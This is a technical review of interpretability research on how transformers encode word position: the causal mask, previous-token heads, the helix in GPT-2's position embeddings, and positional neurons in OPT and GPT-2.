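# Positional signals and previous-token heads in the first layers of transformers

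## What a transformer has to know about position

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a language model, the output at each token is a set of probabilities for the next token. Earlier recurrent networks processed tokens one at a time, so their computation followed the order of the words. A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, which makes training faster but means that word order has to enter the computation some other way.

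Much of this work happens in the first layers. For each token, the network has to recover roughly where it is in the text and which token comes just before it. A model that could not do this would have trouble with "not" in "not good", or with a surname split into three tokens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have learned a fair amount about how this happens. Understanding their results requires knowing only a few parts of the architecture.

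### The parts of the network

The network first looks up a learned vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own vector, and whatever a component adds to it stays there unless a later component cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. The vector can therefore hold signals about position alongside signals about meaning.

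Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head has two jobs, which Elhage and colleagues treat as separable: choosing which positions to read from, and choosing what to copy from them. To settle where to read, the head multiplies the residual stream xᵢ at position i by a learned matrix W_Q, which gives a query, and multiplies the stream at each position j by another matrix W_K, which gives a key. The attention score for the pair is their scaled dot product:

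score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, which are positive and sum to one for each i:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

To settle what to copy, the head multiplies each xⱼ by a matrix W_V, which gives a value. It averages the values using the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at position i:

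output(i) = W_O Σⱼ weight(i, j) W_V xⱼ

"Attention Is All You Need" defines attention for all positions at once as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. A head's query and key matrices determine its attention weights, while its value and output matrices determine what information it moves between positions, so a picture of the attention weights shows only part of what the head does.

A feed-forward network follows the attention heads. In the original design, it is FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Each entry of max(0, xW₁ + b₁) is a neuron, which stays at zero unless the input x points far enough in a particular direction. The same network runs separately at every position, so a neuron can respond to position only if the residual stream already contains a position signal.

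Transformers also use a rescaling step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Vaswani and colleagues placed it after each addition to the stream, whereas GPT-2 and most later models apply it to the copy of the stream that each component reads. For analysis, Elhage and colleagues fold everything except an input-dependent scaling factor into the neighbouring weight matrices.

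### How attention loses word order, and how a mask restores some of it

Suppose a head has no information about position and can attend to every token. In both "dog ate man" and "man ate dog", the query at "ate" depends only on the word "ate", and each key depends only on its own word. If the scores are 2 for "dog", 0 for "ate" and 1 for "man", softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The formula doesn't use word positions, so the weights and the head's output at "ate" are the same in both sentences. The same is true at "dog" and "man". The network therefore ends up with the same vector for each word in both sentences, and nothing in these vectors indicates who ate whom.

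Adding layers does not help, because the next layer starts from identical vectors, and the feed-forward network and LayerNorm process each position separately. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, a property mathematicians call permutation equivariance. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states this as a theorem about any transformer without a positional signal and proves it by induction over the layers. The theorem is too broad as worded, because the proof requires every token to be able to attend to every other token, and most language models restrict attention.

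The restriction is the causal mask, the rule that a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so the designers set every later position's score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. With the mask, the head's output at "ate" differs between the two sentences. In "dog ate man" it can attend to "dog" and "ate", with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so it copies mostly from "dog". In "man ate dog" it can attend to "man" and "ate", with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so it copies mostly from "man". *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses "man ate dog" to make the same point.

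One masked layer recovers only part of the word order. The last word of a sentence can attend to all the words before it, but a single layer gives it the same average for "dog ate" and "ate dog". The order of the earlier words reaches the last position only in the next layer, after the first layer has made the vectors at "dog" and "ate" depend on which word came first.

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, proved that masked attention is sensitive to token order. On German-to-English translation, their model scored 34.71 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, with position encodings in all its attention. Removing the encodings only from the masked attention in the decoder, the half of the network that writes the translation, lowered the score to 34.49, and removing them everywhere lowered it to 14.47. They also trained language models in which all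 the attention is masked. Perplexity (lower is better) was 30.92 with no encoding, 30.97 with the original 2017 encoding and 24.28 with their own. In that test, the original encoding gave no measurable benefit beyond the mask, but their encoding helped considerably.

### Where the position signal comes from

Vaswani and colleagues encode each position as a fixed vector of sines and cosines, which the network adds to the token's vector before the first layer. The wavelengths range from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. Moving a fixed number of tokens is a linear operation on the position vector, which they hoped would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative distance.

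"Attention Is All You Need" also tested learned position vectors, with one trainable vector per position added in the same place, and got nearly identical results. GPT-2 uses learned vectors.

Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream. It rotates the queries and keys by angles proportional to position, so that the score for a pair of tokens depends on the distance between them, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* It has become the dominant choice in openly available models, according to Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*

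A designer can also omit explicit positional encodings and rely on the causal mask alone, an approach called NoPE. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that after one layer of masked attention, vectors at nearby positions tend to be more similar than vectors at distant ones, even in a network with random, untrained weights.

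These sources overlap, since a causal language model has the mask whatever else its designers add. Ruscio and colleagues point out that the softmax denominator at position i, counting from zero, has i + 1 terms, so the weights depend on absolute position even when every score depends only on distance. In three families of open models with rotary encoding, they estimated that the mask accounted for 49 to 80 percent of the absolute-position signal over the first five tokens, where the signal was strongest. The estimate assumes that the contributions of the mask and the residual stream add up, which they regard as approximate. Still, it is a reason not to explain a model's positional behaviour by its official encoding alone.

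### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head is an attention head that puts most of its weight on the token immediately before the current one. To find such heads, researchers run a model on a batch of texts and lay out each head's weights as a grid, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. The causal mask empties everything above the main diagonal. Weight on the previous token falls on the diagonal just below the main one, and averaging along it gives a score for the head:

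previous-token score = mean of weight(i, i − 1) over all positions i ≥ 1 and all texts

A perfect previous-token head scores 1. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all available tokens scores about 0.07 on texts of 50 tokens and less than 0.01 on texts of 1,024, so the length of text the researchers used matters.

Heads attend to the previous token to different degrees, and any cut-off for calling one a previous-token head is a convention. Heads with the same average score can also behave differently. A head with a score of 0.4 might give the previous token a modest weight everywhere, or nearly all its weight at two tokens in five and almost none at the others. Some heads come close to attending only to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues show one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. That head seems to attend purely by relative position.

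### Ablation and patching

A high score shows where a head reads from, but testing whether the rest of the network depends on that head requires an intervention, such as ablation. Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring what gets worse. The crudest version sets the output to zero. This can push the residual stream into states that never occurred in training, so many researchers substitute the head's average output over many texts. Ablation also needs a control, because removing almost any part of a network may do some harm. Ruscio and colleagues, for example, compare zeroing a chosen group of heads with zeroing the same number of random ones.

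Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two names comes first, and stores the activations from one run. They then repeat the other run, replacing a single activation, such as one head's output at one position, with its stored counterpart. If the prediction moves towards that of the stored run, that activation carried at least part of the difference between the prompts. Both methods can miss relevant components. For example, if two heads do the same job, ablating either one may change the prediction very little.

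### Positional heads in 2019

Researchers had noticed heads that attend mostly to neighbouring tokens well before they applied these methods to such heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation from English into Russian, German and French. They concentrated on the encoder, which processes the source sentence and has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to the next token as easily as to the previous one. They counted a head as positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice, that position was one token back or one token ahead. A head that always gave the previous token a weight of 0.3 and spread the rest thinly would pass this test, with a previous-token score of only 0.3. But every positional head they found had an average largest weight above 0.8.

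Voita and colleagues had evidence beyond the weights. They traced predictions back through the network, dividing the credit among the heads, and found that the positional heads were mostly among the most important. They also pruned the model by training the encoder further with a penalty that switched heads off. Removing 38 of the 48 heads from one English–Russian encoder lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU, and the heads with recognisable functions, including positional ones, were the last to be removed. This was an early test similar to ablation, but less strict because the remaining heads could adapt. When few heads remained, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

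*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words and also works without a causal mask. On average across 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

The attention patterns in BERT are weak evidence of what these heads do. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a separator token that marks the end of a segment, but the gradients indicated that changing those weights would hardly affect the output. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to this token when it has no useful information to retrieve. Another head, in layer 4, linked a noun to the noun it modifies (as "stock" modifies "market" in "stock market") with 70.4 percent accuracy, but the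 rule "take the next word" achieves 70.2 percent, so the score cannot show whether the head tracks compound nouns or merely the next word.

Clark and colleagues knew the general objection and cited Jain and Wallace, who had argued that attention weights often disagree with other measures of importance, and that one can often change them substantially without changing the prediction. They replied that they wanted to find out what information a model had learned, not to explain its predictions. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open how the network used the information a head retrieved from the neighbouring token. Neither of the 2019 papers traced a positional head's output to the later components that read it. Elhage and colleagues did so two years later in very small models, where the output was read by an induction head, which helps the model continue a sequence that has appeared before.

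## The helix in GPT-2's learned position vectors

GPT-2, the family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, gets most of its information about position from a table of learned vectors. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so its table has 1,024 rows, each with 768 numbers. The design doesn't constrain how neighbouring rows relate, so any order among them comes from training.

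Training placed GPT-2's position vectors along a curve, though a simpler encoding might have been enough. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, points out that an engineer could reserve one of the 768 entries for the position number and leave the rest for meaning. All the position vectors would then lie on a straight line.

### The shape of the table

Yedidia applied principal component analysis to the position vectors. The method subtracts the average vector p̄, finds the direction u₁ along which the resulting vectors vary most, then the direction u₂ that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The coordinate of position t along direction k is (pₜ − p̄) · uₖ. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for about 90 percent of the variance. Plotted along those three, the positions trace a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, with the start of the text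 at one end and the end at the other.

Others had already noticed that many entries of the position vectors look like sine waves when plotted against position, and that the similarity between two vectors rises and falls periodically with the distance between their positions. A helix explains both observations, because each of the 768 entries is roughly a mixture of the helix's three coordinates, two of which are waves, and two points on a helix are more alike when they are a whole number of turns apart.

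A few positions do not fit the helix, and position 0 is such an outlier that Yedidia leaves it out of the plots. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that the entries of its vector have an exceptionally high variance. They think this helps to make the first token an attention sink, a token that receives attention weight that isn't useful elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports related evidence from layers 4 to 11. The key that a head derives from position 0 tends to point the same way as the head's query bias, a constant added to every query, while the keys from other positions tend to point away from it. The bias therefore raises the score of position 0 whatever the current token is. This role may explain why the vector for position 0 lies off the helix.

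The unusual vector at position 1023, the last one, looks more like an accident of training. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* suggests that it is unusual because the causal mask prevents any other position from attending to it. Kamoda and colleagues add that the model never had to predict a 1,025th token, so the last position contributes nothing to the training loss either. The last vector therefore gets no training signal. Consistent with this, its variance is very low, and the attention scores that one first-layer head computes from position alone are flat for position 1023, whereas the curves for 1019 to 1022 largely overlap.

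The first hundred or so positions in OpenAI's models are a milder exception, where the helix is less regular. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 positions and analysed the other 924, the irregularity disappeared and three directions explained substantially more of the variance. OpenAI's models also seem to space the first few positions more widely. This might be useful, since the difference between the second and fifth tokens of a text probably matters more than the difference between the 802nd and the 805th, but Yedidia did not test it.

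Yedidia made the same plots for nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained by researchers at Stanford. Eight show a clear helix. The curve for gpt2-xl, the largest of OpenAI's four, is only faintly helical, and Yedidia has no explanation for this. The Stanford models' curves are shakier and have more loops than OpenAI's. Three directions explain less of their variance, and removing the first 100 positions hardly changes them. Stanford trained its models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, while OpenAI used a private dataset, but it is unclear whether this accounts for the differences.

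### Position in the later layers

The table describes only what enters the first layer. Song and Zhong looked for position throughout the network by splitting each residual-stream vector into four parts. Write h(c, t) for the vector at position t of text c, in some chosen layer. Then

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional component pos(t) is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context component ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ, and resid(c, t) is the remainder. As a one-dimensional example, suppose one text has the values 1 and 3 at its two positions and another has 5 and 9. The overall mean is 4.5, the positional components are −1.5 and +1.5, and the context components are −2.5 and +2.5. The first value of the first text is then 1 = 4.5 − 1.5 − 2.5 + 0.5, where the last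 term is the residual.

Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's positional component follows a smooth, low-dimensional curve, often a spiral, in layer after layer. They estimated its rank, the number of dimensions it occupies, at about 11. Its relative norm on OpenWebText was 0.84. This measure compares the component's size with that of the vectors after μ is removed, so it does not mean that 84 percent of what GPT-2 represents is position. For Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, the relative norm was 0.14. This gap is expected, since any positional component in Llama 2 has to arise indirectly, for example through the causal mask.

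A rank of 11 is compatible with Yedidia's three dimensions because the two numbers measure different objects in different ways. Yedidia analysed the weights in the table, before any layer has run, and measured how much of the variance the top three directions hold. Song and Zhong averaged the activations that the model computes on real text and estimated the rank, which counts weak directions as well as strong ones. Even for a single set of vectors, three directions could hold 90 percent of the variance while eight more shared most of the rest.

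The layers can also add dimensions. If a feed-forward neuron receives a wave cos(wt) and cuts off its negative half, the output contains waves at two and four times the original frequency, and each new frequency can take up two more dimensions. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found direct signs of structure beyond three dimensions. They averaged GPT-2's residual stream over 128 passages from old books and over the middle layers, reduced it to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. Every pair shows a clear pattern across positions. (They name GPT-2 Large as their model but count only 12 blocks, which is the depth of GPT-2 small, so it is uncertain which of the two they plotted.)

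### Keeping position apart from meaning

Adding a position vector to a token vector could make both harder to recover. If the two kinds of vector pointed in similar directions, a later layer might fail to distinguish one word at position 3 from another word at position 6. The risk is small if they are nearly orthogonal (their dot products are near zero), because a head can then read one with little interference from the other.

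Several measurements suggest that GPT-2's token vectors are close to orthogonal to its position vectors. In reply to a reader, Yedidia plotted both sets of vectors for GPT-2 small, and the plot showed that the token vectors have little of their length in the three main position directions. Kamoda and colleagues report that the average covariance between position and token vectors is 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token vector. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, Gibson (2025) reports that the largest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position vector is 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. That maximum belongs to a "glitch token", a vocabulary entry on which models behave strangely.

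Gibson's maximum cosine alone does not show that training pushed the position and token vectors apart, because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. The largest cosine between a single position vector and 50,257 random vectors, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, would be about 0.15. This is a rough comparison, since real token vectors are not random. Yedidia's plot is better evidence because it concerns the directions that carry most of the positional signal.

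Song and Zhong found that the positional and context components are nearly orthogonal in later layers as well. Their method does not guarantee this, because subtracting averages makes each component sum to zero but does not constrain the angle between pos(t) and ctx(c).

### What the curve makes easy

Consider an idealised helix with one circular motion and a steady climb:

pₜ = (cos wt, sin wt, ct)

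The number w is the angle turned per token and c is the height gained per token. Suppose a head at position t needs the vector for the position k tokens earlier. The standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a difference give

cos(w(t − k)) = cos(wk) cos(wt) + sin(wk) sin(wt)

sin(w(t − k)) = cos(wk) sin(wt) − sin(wk) cos(wt)

and the height is c(t − k) = ct − ck. In vector form this is

pₜ₋ₖ = Rₖ pₜ − (0, 0, ck)

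where Rₖ rotates the first two coordinates backwards by the angle wk and leaves the third alone. Neither Rₖ nor the shift depends on t. The same rotation and the same shift take position 57 to position 56 and position 801 to position 800. A head can store both in its query weights and query bias, so it does not have to learn a separate rule for each of 1,024 positions.

A reader of Yedidia's post suggested that the purpose of the helix is this "look back N tokens" operation. Another reader objected that a straight line would work just as well, which is true for the shift itself. If adjacent positions on a line are c apart, subtracting ck moves every position back by k without rotation.

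The advantage of the curve appears in the attention score. Suppose the head builds a query equal to pₜ₋ₖ and compares it with the position vector pₛ of each earlier token s. The dot product is

pₜ₋ₖ · pₛ = cos(w(t − k − s)) + c²(t − k)s

On a straight line only the last term is present, and it grows with s, so the highest score goes to the latest position the mask allows, which is the current token rather than the previous one. Other weights don't help, because the dot product of a fixed query with evenly spaced points on a line always rises, always falls or stays constant. A cosine can peak in the middle, and this one peaks at s = t − k. It peaks again one full turn earlier, but the last term lowers the scores of earlier turns. The last term also shifts the main peak slightly towards the current token, unless the head gives the height less weight. This argument leaves out LayerNorm, which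 complicates the real calculation.

The toy helix also separates adjacent positions poorly. If one turn takes, say, 400 tokens, the cosine at the correct position exceeds its value one token away by 1 − cos(2π/400), or about 0.00012. To score the correct token 2 higher than its neighbour, which gives it roughly seven times the weight, the head would have to multiply the cosine by about 16,000. With a turn every 20 tokens, a factor of about 41 would be enough. Slow loops are good for finding the right neighbourhood, but faster waves make it much easier to pick out the token exactly one position back. In GPT-2, such waves could lie in the 10 percent of variance outside Yedidia's three directions, so that remainder shouldn't be dismissed as noise. Determining how GPT-2 small's previous-token head actually reads the position vectors requires examining the head's weights as well as the shape of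 the table.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studies a language model that represents the number of characters in the current line along a helix, which could help it decide when to break the line. Fine-tuning produced two models with different versions of this helix, one of them by directly training the activations to match an ideal helix. Patching helix activations from either fine-tuned model into the original lowered its line-breaking error only from 13.5 to 12.9. The model and the quantity differ from those in GPT-2's case, but the result suggests that the shape of a representation is weak evidence that a model uses it.

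### Why training might produce a helix

Of the explanations here, only Song and Zhong's is backed by a theorem. It concerns the Gram matrix, whose entry for positions s and t is the dot product pos(s) · pos(t). Song and Zhong proved that if these entries change smoothly with s and t, a small number of slow waves can closely approximate the whole matrix, with fewer waves needed the smoother the entries are. Each wave needs only one or two dimensions, so the position vectors must lie close to a low-dimensional space.

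The theorem assumes smoothness. Song and Zhong argue that this assumption suits models of natural language, which is plausible because shifting a sentence by one token rarely changes what its words mean. But they don't prove that training must produce smoothness. Curves other than a helix can also be smooth and low-dimensional, such as a gentle arc that never completes a turn.

Some of the helical appearance may come from plotting the vectors' principal components. If the dot product of two position vectors depends only on the distance between them, their principal components are approximately sine and cosine waves, apart from effects at the ends, whatever purpose the vectors serve. But plotting doesn't fully explain the loops in GPT-2. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) computed cosine similarities directly between GPT-2's position vectors and found that they rise and fall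 regularly with distance, which would not happen if the curve never looped back.

Readers of Yedidia's post offered two more explanations. One is that LayerNorm makes a straight line a poor way to encode position. If the position vectors were multiples of a single direction and no token vector were added, LayerNorm's rescaling would make positions 10 and 900 identical. The model does add a token vector first, so LayerNorm would distort position without erasing it completely. Far along the line, the position vector would be much larger than the token vector, so little of the word would be left after rescaling. Moving the line away from the origin avoids the complete collapse, but the directions of successive points still get closer together towards the far end.

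The other explanation is that a helix keeps the position vectors short. If successive positions have to stay some minimum distance apart, a straight line of 1,024 positions is at least 1,023 times that distance long, and its ends lie far from the origin. If something in training keeps vectors short, whether LayerNorm or a penalty on large weights, the line has to bend. A circle fits into a small space but eventually returns to its start, so two positions would share a vector. A helix avoids this overlap by climbing slowly as it circles.

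Gibson provides some evidence that bears on both ideas. In GPT-2 small, medium and large, the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, so the curve stays near the surface of a sphere. Gibson also gives a reason why this would be useful. If a token vector e is orthogonal to a position vector p of constant length C, the length of their sum is

|e + p| ≈ √(|e|² + C²)

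which does not depend on the position. LayerNorm then shrinks the token's part by the same factor wherever the word appears. If the position vectors grew steadily longer, as they would along a line leading away from the origin, the same word would reach the first attention layer with a weaker signal late in the text than early on.

GPT-2 roughly satisfies the formula's assumptions, so the formula roughly holds. Like the LayerNorm and bounded-length arguments, though, it only explains why constant length is convenient. These arguments suggest that a straight line would be a poor solution, but they don't show that gradient descent produced a helix for these reasons. A direct test would be to train matching models with and without LayerNorm, or with different penalties on large weights, and compare the curves. Neither Yedidia nor Gibson did this.

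### How general the helix is

*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* also finds a helix in a smaller model, which has two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Positions 0 and 1023 are again exceptions. The dot product between two position vectors falls as the positions get further apart, then begins to oscillate, as it would for a helix.

Other models with learned position vectors vary a great deal. Luo and Love compared cosine similarities between position vectors in several families. Similarity should oscillate with distance on a helix with distinct turns, and steadily decline on a curve that bends only gently. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the 125-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter models oscillate, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model comes close to a steady decline. In OPT, a family trained on general text, the pattern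 does not depend on size in any simple way. The 350-million-parameter model resembles GPT-2, while the 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones lack the periodic pattern. CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code. Its 110-million-parameter model oscillates differently from GPT-2, and its 1.5-billion-parameter model differs from both.

Luo and Love describe the oscillations as strong in every size of GPT-2, which would include gpt2-xl, where Yedidia found the helix very faint. Both findings can be right, because cosine similarity uses all the dimensions of the vectors, and a curve can wind through more than three dimensions without looking like a coil in any three-dimensional plot.

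Luo and Love compare 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles with the text in forward, backward or permuted order. In all three, the similarity between position vectors declines weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dips below zero and returns to zero. These models have the same architecture as the original GPT-2 but lack its strong oscillations, so the architecture does not guarantee a pronounced helix. The permuted model also fits poorly with the look-back explanation, because a model trained on scrambled text should have less use for the token just before the current one, yet its position vectors show much the same weak pattern. Luo and Love suggest that periodicity may help to tell distant positions apart, but they leave open whether the oscillations help the model or are artefacts of training.

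Song and Zhong trained a transformer on arithmetic and found that its positional component lacked the smooth structure they saw in language models. This fits their view that the smoothness comes from language. In an addition problem, neighbouring positions can have quite different roles, such as the last digit of one number and the plus sign after it, so there is less reason for their vectors to be similar.

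A helix in a model's activations is also weaker evidence that training produces helices when the designers put waves into the input. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) extracted the positional part of the vectors in a translation model and found a helix in both the encoder and the decoder. That model encoded position with fixed sines and cosines, so the result shows that the helix survives the layers but gives little evidence about whether training would have discovered it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) is closer to the GPT-2 case because it found a helix in how the language model GPT-J represents numbers, which the designers had not built in.

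Rotary encoding has no table of position vectors, so the only thing to inspect is whatever trace of position reaches the residual stream. Ning and colleagues plotted that trace for LLaMa-7B, using 64 passages of 2,048 tokens and the same six-component method as for GPT-2. The early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, though even this pattern disappears in the weaker components. Ning and colleagues cannot tell whether the shape comes from rotary encoding or from attention outputs stabilizing as more tokens become available. The second possibility would produce roughly this kind of tail on its own. If a head averages evenly over all the tokens so far, one new token makes up a third of the average at the third position and a thousandth at the thousandth, so the average changes quickly at first and then hardly at all.

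## Neurons and features that fire in ranges of positions

If a feed-forward neuron reads a wave from the residual stream, such as one coordinate of GPT-2's helix, it fires at positions where the wave is high enough and is inactive at the rest. This turns a smooth position signal into a set of ranges with definite edges.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons in OPT that fire in ranges of positions. OPT is Meta's family of open models with learned position vectors, and they studied sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They were first looking for "dead" neurons, which never fire on a large and varied collection of text. They found that some neurons fire only at the first few positions, whatever the text, so they searched more widely for positional neurons.

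### A test for positional neurons

OPT's neurons output exactly zero unless their input is positive, so it is easy to say when one is active. Voita and colleagues recorded this on full-length texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of code. For each neuron they computed f(t), the share of texts in which it fires at position t, and f, its firing rate over all positions. They then calculated the mutual information between firing and position:

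I = (1/T) Σₜ [ f(t) log(f(t)/f) + (1 − f(t)) log((1 − f(t))/(1 − f)) ]

Here T is 2,048. The result measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. If the neuron fires equally often everywhere, f(t) equals f, so both logarithms and I are zero. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69, for a neuron that always fires at half of the positions and never at the other half. Voita and colleagues selected neurons with a value above 0.05.

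Take a neuron that fires at exactly 20 positions, whatever the text. Its overall rate f is 20/2,048, or about 0.0098. At each of the 20 positions f(t) is 1, and the bracket equals log(1/0.0098), about 4.63. At each of the other 2,028 it equals log(1/0.9902), about 0.0098. The average is

I ≈ (20 × 4.63 + 2,028 × 0.0098) / 2,048 ≈ 0.055

so the neuron just passes. One that fires at only 17 positions scores 0.048 and fails, and one that fires at only the first five scores 0.017. The threshold can therefore exclude the very neurons that prompted the search, even if position determines their behaviour completely. (Voita and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the smallest passing number would be 12 positions instead of 18.)

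The threshold also admits some neurons that depend heavily on the text. A neuron that fires 34 percent of the time in the first half of a text and 66 percent in the second scores about 0.052, although position alone poorly predicts whether it will fire. The shape of f(t) is therefore more informative than the score.

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons they found by how their firing varies with position. Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the text. Two-sided neurons have one range where they always fire and another where they never do, and most of them switch only once. One-sided neurons have only one of these two kinds of range. For example, a neuron might never fire after position 500 but fire before it only on some texts. The remaining neurons depend on position but have no range where they always fire or never fire. Each type has strong and weak versions. A strong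 oscillatory neuron fires in the same ranges in encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code, which is good evidence that the content of the text has little effect on when it fires.

### Ten neurons that cover the whole text

The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong oscillatory neurons. The ranges of positions where they fire are similar except for a shift. The shifts are so regular that the ten neurons together cover all 2,048 positions, and none of them is redundant.

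Suppose each neuron is on for 200 tokens, then off for 200, and so on. If a second neuron has the same pattern shifted by 100 tokens, the pair distinguishes four stretches of 100 tokens in every cycle of 400. Ten neurons with shifts of 20 tokens distinguish 20 stretches of 20. These neurons don't indicate which cycle the token is in, but a few two-sided neurons that switch at different points could. Voita and colleagues think that small OPT models can determine absolute position fairly accurately from this combination. A resolution of 20 tokens would still be far too coarse to identify the previous token.

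The source of the oscillation is unclear. Luo and Love compared position vectors in the same model, OPT-125M, and found no periodic pattern. The oscillation may lie in directions that contribute little to the overall similarity between position vectors, or the first layer may produce it. Voita and colleagues did not trace the neurons' inputs back to the position table.

### Model size and training time

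Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Two-sided neurons also disappear between 13 billion and 66 billion parameters, and one-sided neurons become more important. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models probably rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. They may be right, but they tested one neuron at a time, so they would have missed a position signal spread across many weakly positional neurons.

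Another possible explanation is that the larger OPT models lack oscillatory neurons only because they were trained for too few steps. Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on OpenWebText and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had very strong positional neurons at all three points, but oscillatory ones only at the last.

They also trained a matching model without any position encoding. After 300,000 batches it had many strong positional neurons, including some that indicate whether the position is above or below a threshold, but no oscillatory ones. Voita and colleagues propose that such models encode position through positional neurons. These neurons can be at most the second step, because they need a position signal as input and only masked attention can supply one in this model. The absence of oscillatory neurons is weak evidence that such a model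 can't learn them, because they appeared late even in the model with position vectors.

Positional neurons become more prominent and then less so over roughly the first third of the network's layers. This rise and fall repeats over the remaining layers, with weaker patterns. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers use position to detect short local patterns and the later ones use it for longer contexts, but they do not test this.

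Positional neurons fit poorly with a popular account of feed-forward layers, in which each neuron matches a pattern in the text and raises the probability of suitable next tokens. Strongly positional neurons do not respond to any pattern in the text, and their contributions to the residual stream do not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens.

These results are all correlational. Voita and colleagues did not ablate any positional neurons, so it is unknown whether later layers use their output, or how much worse the predictions would be without it. The evidence also comes from a single family of models, all but one of which used learned position vectors.

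### Similar neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, extended the evidence to a second model family, GPT-2. They compared five versions of GPT-2 small, and five of GPT-2 medium, that differed only in the random seed for training. For each neuron in one version, they searched the other four for the neurons whose activity correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if these correlations exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium were universal, and the proportion in GPT-2 small was higher, at 4.16 percent.

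Gurnee and colleagues used the same mutual-information measure to find positional neurons among the universal neurons. Most were in the first three layers, and they showed a variety of patterns. Because these neurons recur across random seeds, they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The existence of positional neurons is still a little puzzling because, as Gurnee and colleagues remark, the position table can already represent any on-off pattern that a purely positional neuron could add. If the table and the neurons carry overlapping information, ablating the neurons might do little harm even in a model that normally uses them. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same puzzle about neurons that respond to the previous token, such as one that nearly always fires when that token contains a comma and rarely fires otherwise. These previous-token neurons are most common in layers 4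 to 6, and their presence suggests that the model can get the same information in several ways.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) comes closest to an ablation of positional neurons. It reports that removing universal neurons from GPT-2 models significantly raised the loss, and that those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. But the ablation covered universal neurons of every kind, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that many in the first two layers respond to particular words. The positional neurons' share of these effects is therefore unknown.

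### Position features in a sparse autoencoder

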